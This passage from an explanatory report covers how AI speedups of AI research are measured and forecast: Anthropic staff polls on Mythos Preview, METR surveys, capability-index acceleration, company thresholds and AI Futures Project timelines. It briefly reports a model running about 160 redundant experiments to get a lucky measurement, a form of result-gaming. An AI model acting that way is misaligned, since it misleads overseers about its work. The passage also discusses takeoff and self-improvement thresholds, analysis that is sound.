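So nobody could answer 4. The geometric mean could still be about 4 (if half the staff chose 3 and half chose 5, it would be 3.9). But the median of 130 answers is 4 only if exactly 65 people chose 3 or less and the other 65 chose 5 or more. The June essay probably used "median" loosely to mean the geometric mean, or Anthropic interpolated between the answers.

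People chose whether to take part in the poll, and those who had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview were told to skip it, so the result represents interested users of the model better than it does the research staff as a whole. Anthropic considered the poll somewhat useful for tracking change over time but was very unsure of the number itself. In June, the company expected the true gain to have been "somewhat lower", but still thought it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

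### Greenblatt's estimate and the replies

Greenblatt had only the April wording when he wrote his essay for Redwood Research. He thought a fourfold labour speedup very unlikely. He guessed that the speedup was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, though he called this guess low in confidence and precision. He also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

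A remark by Amodei fits the lower figure. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he put the gain from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the pace of AI progress as a whole, this implies a labour speedup of 1.4 to 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. But his phrase was "total factor speed up", which could mean something else. Staff had also used Mythos Preview little or not at all at the time.

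Greenblatt objected to the vagueness of the claim as much as to its size. Taken literally, the figure meant a radical situation that would have moved his forecasts forward by years. Anthropic had not published the survey question or made clear how far it believed the answer. He asked it to give the details, admit it if the survey had been low-effort, and state its leaders' own estimate of the labour speedup. On 16 April, Anthropic published the question and its doubts, but it still gave no labour speedup estimate of its own.

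One reader doubted that any evidence would convince Greenblatt of a fourfold gain, since he would presumably distrust a later survey as much as this one. That seems unfair, because Greenblatt had described surveys that would change his mind, and he replied that he also relied on conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the model. But those sources make his figure of 1.55 as hard for outsiders to check as Anthropic's figure of 4. Another reader thought that convincing evidence would reveal more about Anthropic's internal processes than the company would accept, which is a real obstacle.

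Another reader suggested why staff might overestimate. People who have just received a much better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their time and are now quick, and haven't yet noticed which tasks are now holding them up. Someone whose 20 hours of weekly coding now take two may well feel five or ten times as productive, but their other 20 hours of work haven't changed, so the old 40-hour week still takes 22 hours. The reader added that most employees could experience a fourfold gain while the company hardly sped up, if a few essential steps stayed as slow as before. Greenblatt agreed in principle but doubted that this was the main reason the true figure was lower, because a company can move people to the work that is holding it up.

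In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff also overestimated what Mythos Preview had done. Anthropic heard several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. It followed up each one and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and this looked like a discovery. Mistaking execution for discovery matters more for the removal test than for the speedup, because reliable execution saves a researcher a great deal of time but would stop if nobody specified the approach.

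Another commenter proposed correcting the poll by the error METR measured in its trial, and got a gain of 1.5 at most. The result depends heavily on the method of correction. Developers in the trial underestimated the time they needed with AI by about 40 percentage points. A fourfold gain means needing 25% of the old time, so adding 40 points gives 65%, or a gain of about 1.5. But the developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the fourfold gain by that factor gives 2.7. The trial covered only sixteen developers using the tools of early 2025, so it can't show which correction suits Anthropic's researchers a year later.

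### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR tried to ask better questions in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked three questions about the value of their work and one about speed.

METR asked people three questions about value. The first was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The answer is close to a labour speedup, because three months at normal speed are equivalent to one month at triple speed. Another question was how many copies of them, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is parallel labour. The remaining question was about a fraction of the value, and METR intended its answer to be roughly one divided by the number of months.

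The median gains in value were between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3. METR had expected the gain in speed to be higher, because people take on low-value tasks that AI has made quick. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast, but if the website hardly matters, the gain in value is close to nothing.

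The answers about value were less consistent with each other. The team of four would have needed three months or nine times as many people, but METR's respondents did not clearly give higher numbers for copies than for months. Their answers about the fraction also disagreed with their answers in months. Many respondents probably had one general impression of how much AI helped and answered every question with it.

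METR also examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because of what they said AI could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

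METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

METR's sample is another problem, because many participants were found on GitHub, on X and through its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Surveys in general have also shown larger gains than experiments, but exaggeration may not explain the whole difference. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

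METR worded the question the same way for each date. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again to see whether the gains they report later match their predictions.

### Could it replace a junior colleague?

In a separate survey, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, which is closer to the removal test. One thought it already could. Four thought there was at least an even chance that it could after three months of work on the tools and instructions around the model.

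Roughly two thirds said it could already do a day's work by itself, even when the task was somewhat ambiguous. They were much less confident that it could handle ambiguous tasks lasting a week, or that it understood the organisation's priorities. Anthropic suspected that there would be even fewer favourable answers about replacement if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with an earlier model.

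So people at the same company credited the same model with a fourfold gain, and nearly all thought it couldn't yet replace a junior colleague, which is compatible with that gain. Even the survey's standard for replacement was easier to meet than removing the staff. By "replacement", Anthropic meant that the company should stop hiring at that level, except perhaps to watch for sabotage. It could do that and still depend entirely on senior researchers to choose the work.

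### Better questions, and models nobody else can use

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting than from a representative sample. That would reduce confusion about the question, but people who forecast AI progress may already have a strong view of the answer.

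He would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey in the same way at every company. A reader of the Redwood Research essay suggested that Greenblatt or the AI Futures Project could at least write the questions, since companies might lack the time or not know what to ask.

Researchers would probably give lower estimates if asked how many hours AI saves them rather than how many times faster it makes them. Someone who works four times as fast with AI can do what used to be a 40-hour week's work in 10 hours, saving 30 hours. But the work they now do in a 40-hour week would have taken 160 hours without AI, so by that measure they save 120 hours, and few people would think of giving that answer.

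METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but their answer had no consequences, so it is weak evidence of how much they value the tools. For a future survey, METR suggests actually taking away some people's AI for a month. It also suggests asking employers what payment they would accept to lose the tools, because employers get most of the benefit.

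Even a poor survey may be the best evidence available about an unreleased model. Greenblatt considered the Mythos Preview poll almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up AI research, since outsiders could otherwise only extrapolate from weaker models. Companies have better evidence but keep much of it private. In July 2026, Anthropic said that it combined staff estimates with records of AI use and output, but published only a limited part of this evidence for competitive reasons. It did disclose that the acceleration came mostly from carrying out engineering work, and much less from research judgement.

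Repeating the same poll for each new model would make the answers more useful. Anthropic had wanted to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. If the same people exaggerate by a similar factor for both models, the ratio between their answers is still about right. A sudden jump in that ratio could be the first sign to outsiders that a new model has changed how research is done, months before they can test the model themselves.

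## The pace of AI progress and the thresholds companies set on it

If AI makes research faster, new models should also improve faster. Better models are the purpose of AI R&D, so we can measure their improvement directly, without having to decide what a line of code is worth or whether staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. But progress can speed up for many reasons besides AI. The cause matters because AI companies have safety policies that call for extra precautions once AI-driven progress passes a certain pace.

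### A bend in Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company began to look for such a change. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, Anthropic put them on a single scale using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Applying this method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks gave Anthropic its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Anthropic then kept only its own record-setting models, fitted one straight line to the scores of the earlier ones and another to those of the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast in the later period.

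The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the start of the later period. The range is wide because the later line is fitted to very few models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score imprecise. Anthropic later estimated the older trend at about 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. With only one model that far ahead, this could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

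Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but did not think AI had doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who said AI had not helped significantly. But interviews can miss help that is spread across many small tasks. If agents let a researcher test 40 ideas instead of 10 and one of them works, the researcher can truthfully say the idea was their own.

Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the bend, the help would have come from models before Mythos Preview. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt called this reasoning backwards, because if weaker AIs had caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause an even larger one.

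Anthropic's main consideration was that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged this from talking with staff and watching research there. In one example of the model's failings, it finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, many of them reruns of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

Anthropic was therefore using something like a removal test to answer a question about speed. It reasoned that so much talent and compute already goes into improving models that, to double the pace, an AI would have to replace many senior researchers or have extreme specialised skills. METR (2026) made a related objection, that Anthropic's February risk report had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The economic models support METR's objection,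 since they allow large speedups while people still do much of the old work.

### From "not yet twice as fast" to about twice

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

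METR saw the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The data aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement was mostly about how much of the acceleration came from AI and whether it would last.

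During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR also made its own estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

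The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

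### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks something simpler than benchmark scores. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on *N* tokens it has not seen before is

loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics was at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the typical probability for the right token (a geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

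The loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss remaining above a floor, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. A steeper fall requires compute to grow much faster or methods to improve much faster.

Research at OpenAI hasn't necessarily sped up as sharply as the curve. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved greatly in that time, but mainly through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, and pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains.

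In the years before 2026, OpenAI therefore made most of its progress elsewhere, which makes that year's steep fall look like a larger acceleration. Suppose one company's loss falls by 0.02 a year and then by 0.10, while a rival's falls by 0.05 a year and then by 0.10. The first company's rate of improvement has risen fivefold and the rival's has only doubled, although both are now improving equally fast.

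The curve also has measurement problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to AI, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly. He saw OpenAI's models go from having little chance of solving open problems in mathematics to solving one after another, and he considers a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027.

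### Separating AI from other causes

Compute was already growing steadily during the older trend, so it can explain a steeper trend only if it has started to grow faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration.

Growth in compute for experiments can make AI's contribution harder to see. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reached 3.5, his formula would make research 5.1 times faster, but the labour speedup would account for only a factor of two. Progress on benchmarks would accelerate less than fivefold if discoveries were also getting harder.

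A new method can also change the pace of progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which it built from a coding test called WeirdML, had not. That test allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Faster research in general would probably have sped up progress on WeirdML somewhat too, so the result suggests that the new training methods caused the acceleration.

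One way to tell whether faster progress comes from a new method or a lasting change is to wait and see if it continues. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. This argument is only moderately strong, because a company that has three good ideas in a year also makes rapid progress.

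METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. But METR considers the 80% very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

Comparing areas of research within one company would provide better evidence. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If AI is the main cause of faster progress, the areas where agents help most should have sped up most. More compute or staff would not produce that pattern unless the company had directed them to the same areas. Anthropic gave METR survey results by team and separate records of progress in pretraining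 and reinforcement learning, so at least some of the data already exists.

### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated R&D that can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other, as Zinner describes it, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings the progress that two would at baseline. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic states that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity.

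On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's research as a whole, not a single model. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, now at METR, had already concluded that the doubling threshold looked crossed.

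Letting expectations count is sensible because changes show up late in benchmark scores. If the AECI had been rising by 13.6 points a year and the rate doubled, a new model three months later would be only 3.4 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, and Anthropic still could not tell whether the trend would continue. The company has also admitted that it once recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

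OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds. Companies revise these policies often, so the table lists the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025.

| | Progress speedup | Replacement of people | Baseline | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one | All its research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | The pace expected without significant AI help, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports |
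| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent | 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Historical rates | Google DeepMind's own governance bodies |

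OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This level measures labour, again relative to 2024. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold, from February 2025, was more specific about acceleration. It used a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example, with 2020–2024 as the baseline.

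The speed thresholds require very different labour speedups. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour speedup of about 5.3 times, and making it five times faster takes about 34 times. OpenAI's highest level would therefore require roughly the 30-fold speedup at which, by Amdahl's law, people keep only 3% of their old work. Google DeepMind's term "substantially" could mean almost any pace between double and five times.

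OpenAI's fixed baseline year is easier to use than Anthropic's baseline, which is how fast a company would now be progressing without AI, because nobody can observe that rate. But the time needed for a given amount of progress also falls when a company buys more chips, so OpenAI would still have to separate the effect of its model from other causes to know whether the model was responsible.

At all three companies, a large enough speedup meets the threshold even if AI doesn't replace the staff. This matters because Anthropic expects to double its pace with models that can't yet do its researchers' jobs.

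### How much uplift a doubling takes

In April, Anthropic expected that doubling the pace of AI progress would require a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Greenblatt estimates that a doubling would require a labour speedup of about 5.3 times, and Kwa estimates about 3.5 times.

Kwa and Greenblatt hardly disagree, since both use a labour exponent of 0.55. Their estimates differ because Kwa's is for a doubling of R&D, while Greenblatt's is for a doubling of AI progress as a whole, a third of which he attributes to larger training runs that faster researchers don't speed up. Anthropic's threshold also concerns progress as a whole, so Greenblatt's 5.3 is the figure to compare with Anthropic's 40.

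The exponent greatly affects how a company interprets its own data. Anthropic's statement would imply an exponent of 0.25, at which a tenfold labour speedup makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, well below the threshold. At Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the same speedup makes progress 2.7 times as fast.

Later evidence supports the lower figures. Infobae reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Still, if the pace of progress doubled while staff were reporting speedups of 12 times or less, Anthropic's figure of about 40 was too high even as a prediction of what its polls would show. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress 1.8 times as fast requires a labour speedup of about 4.2 times, which is within the range consistent with Anthropic's code output.

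OpenAI has published a more direct clue to the exponent, from asking researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad, the formula's exponent on compute must be about 1.4 times its exponent on headcount. If headcount also counts only as its square root, so that quadrupling it helps as much as doubling everyone's speed, the labour exponent is about 0.58, very close to Greenblatt's guess. A labour exponent of 0.25 would mean that losing 40% of the people was no worse than losing 8% of the compute.

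The same answers imply that the agents are worth surprisingly little. Under the square-root rule, a team with 60% of its people is about 77% as productive, so agents that just offset the loss provide a labour speedup of 1.3. The value may be this low because researchers assumed they could still use older agents, or because they were reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically. The ratio between the two answers is more trustworthy than their size, because any general reluctance to trade would affect both.

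## How forecasts use these thresholds

Most forecasters who predict when AI will be able to do research choose an event in which AI replaces people and estimate its date. To judge how near that event is, they increasingly start from how much AI speeds people up today.

### Forecasts of when AI can do without people

In the 2023 debate that Habryka organised, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

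Kokotajlo and Cotra both asked how much compute it would take to train such an AI and when a company would have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he expected AIs to learn mainly from short tasks, with a little training on long ones at the end. Cotra gave more weight to practical difficulties. Language-model products in 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he had wrongly expected some company to always take the fastest route, but he thought the resulting delay would be only a few years.

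Erdil gave this kind of compute model a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, and if it didn't, he saw no other clear path to such an AI. That is enough to produce a very late median. For example, if the chance of success within 40 years is 85% in the first case and 15% in the second, the overall chance is 50%. Most of the gap between 13 and 40 years therefore came from doubt about the whole method, which no single new benchmark result would have removed.

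All three also discussed a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He gave even odds that it would take less than three years. In his simulations, AI's help with AI research during that period made it about 2.5 times shorter.

In a 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast when AI research would reach her three milestones. She expected adequacy, when AIs could make some progress alone, within a couple of years. She thought parity, when losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people, could follow a couple of years later. Supremacy, when output would rise if the people left, could then come within another year. This last gap is shorter because she expected AI at parity to do the work of millions of researchers,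 compared with thousands today. She expected the same milestones in AI production to come later, once AIs could learn physical skills from little data and there were enough robots.

In *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May, Jack Clark of Anthropic (Clark, 2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, which is close to adequacy. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought an AI might train a successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for a model well below the best.

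Clark bases his case on the claim that much of AI research is routine. He argues that most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and lists tests of routine research work where AI scores have risen very quickly. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AIs did worse at training small models to do well on benchmarks, scoring 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

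A forecast of research without people also has to account for the 1% that is inspiration. Clark expects uncreative AIs to keep improving themselves, but more slowly than creative ones would. His forecast depends on whether a field can advance for long just by enlarging and repairing what it already has, and the benchmarks he lists don't test that.

Chan and colleagues reached a similar date by extending recent trends in the length of tasks AI can do. If these trends, which they call tentative, continue, AIs would be able to complete months-long AI R&D projects by the middle of 2028.

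OpenAI has announced goals instead of probabilities. It aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month it declared the goal met. Its next goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express.

A job title is a poor threshold, because people disagree about what an intern does. In October, a month after the announcement, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate had risen from 13% to 35%. A human intern who failed at most half-day tasks might still be useful, and an AI that did the same could save researchers a lot of time. But nobody would expect interns to run the laboratory if everyone else left, so meeting the goal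 is almost no evidence that an AI would pass the removal test.

| Event | What it measures | Forecaster | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace 99% of remote jobs | Replacement | Kokotajlo, Cotra, Erdil | 2023 | Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years |
| AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Automated share | Davidson | 2023 | Even odds of under 3 years |
| AI research adequacy | Removal | Cotra | 2026 | Within a couple of years |
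| AI research parity | Removal | Cotra | 2026 | Perhaps a couple of years later |
| AI research supremacy | Removal | Cotra | 2026 | Within another year |
| AI could build its successor with nobody involved | Removal | Clark | May 2026 | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI completes months-long AI R&D projects | Length of task | Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| "AI research intern" | Unclear | OpenAI | Before May 2026 | September 2026, declared met |
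| Automated AI researcher | Unclear | OpenAI | Before November 2026 | March 2028 |

Forecasters usually treat a speedup, such as AI progress going ten times faster, as a consequence of these events. To many people, though, the speedup would matter more than the moment when researchers become unnecessary. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automates AI R&D, progress could be ten times faster than today about a year and a half later. The calculation depends on a number, *r*, that compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the difficulty, and progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. The result also requires that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute or data, slows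 progress.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed set of milestones. The lowest is the Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best people at virtually all tasks, and artificial superintelligence is better still.

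*AI 2027* assigned each threshold a fixed progress speedup, from 5 times for a superhuman coder to 2,000 times for superintelligence. The group's newer model calculates the speedup as it runs. In the median case, it gives a 32-fold speedup in coding at the Automated Coder threshold. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead expect the true figure to be a little lower, because AIs can be useful even when they do coding tasks less efficiently than people.

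An Automated Coder only has to match what the engineers could do without AI, so with a 32-fold speedup it could qualify by producing just over 3% of the company's coding output. It may produce far more, since its output could jump once it can do the last task that only people could do.

Overall progress at this point could still be only modestly faster. If coding is half of research, the square-root rule converts a 32-fold speedup in coding into a labour speedup of 5.7, and Greenblatt's formula converts that into AI progress about 2.1 times as fast. *AI 2027* gave a figure of 5 times as fast for a somewhat stronger coder.

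AI also affects the forecast dates before it reaches any rung. In the model, people and AIs both supply coding labour. More labour produces better algorithms, which raise *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it). The next AI can then automate a larger share of coding tasks, and the cycle repeats. This share follows an S-shaped curve, which the group lets rise past 100% because otherwise some important coding would always remain for people.

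This feedback matters a lot once the speedup is no longer tiny. Suppose a milestone is three years away at the normal pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and that speedup stays constant, the wait is 21 months. If the extra 0.7 doubles every six months, the wait is about 13 months.

Until August 2026, the group simplified its calculations by assuming that people would progress at the current pace without AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it stopped because AI's help had become too large to ignore, and keeping the assumption would have made the forecast place milestones too early. The group also began to simulate the leading model's training run, since a better algorithm is no use until somebody trains a model with it. That change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation.

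### A year of revisions

The group's dates moved later, then earlier. At the end of 2025, eight months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and his own forecast was now around 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gives 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
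|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as a main reason for expecting an Automated Coder sooner. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year. At a steady doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the milestone forward by about six months, which is more than a third of his total shift. Someone who sees only the new date might attribute the whole shift to faster AI progress.

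The group also checks *AI 2027* against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Errors are easier to catch with this method than with a model, because anyone can see whether a prediction came true. But a scenario can be right about benchmarks and revenue in its first year and still be wrong about what happens later, when AI does the research.

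By August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo puts 80% of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent range runs from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company could delay the date without proving them wrong.

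### The speedup as an input

Time horizons are hard to use in such forecasts because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, the group therefore gave most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

Its simplest version of the method has three parameters. If *u* is the present speedup, *v* the speedup at the Automated Coder and *d* the number of months in which the excess over 1 doubles, the wait in months is

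wait = *d* · log₂((*v* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

The formula uses the excess because a speedup of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. Kokotajlo's medians were a present speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a speedup of 20 at the milestone. The excess has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one parameter at a time shows which of them matters:

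| Speedup now | Doubling time | Speedup at the milestone | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |

A present speedup of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in its second trial, and 4 is what Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Choosing one over the other moves the forecast date by only 20 months, though people have argued fiercely over figures in this range. The doubling time matters more than it seems to, because the wait is proportional to it. The evidence for it is poor. The speedup reported in Anthropic's staff polls rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for Mythos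 Preview being ahead of the company's longer trend raises that to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

If staff exaggerate the excess by a constant factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. The estimate is too short if they exaggerate more as the tools improve, which is quite possible after an exciting release.

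The group also forecast the milestone from the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but he guessed the parameters for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that an unconscious wish to confirm its existing views may have influenced such guesses.

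### What a fourfold speedup would have meant

Greenblatt had used a speedup as an input to his forecasts in April, in an essay for Redwood Research responding to Anthropic's survey. He said that if he came to believe in a true fourfold labour speedup, his median wait for the Automated Coder would fall from 4 years to perhaps 1.3, and his median wait for parity in AI R&D would fall from 5 years to 2.5.

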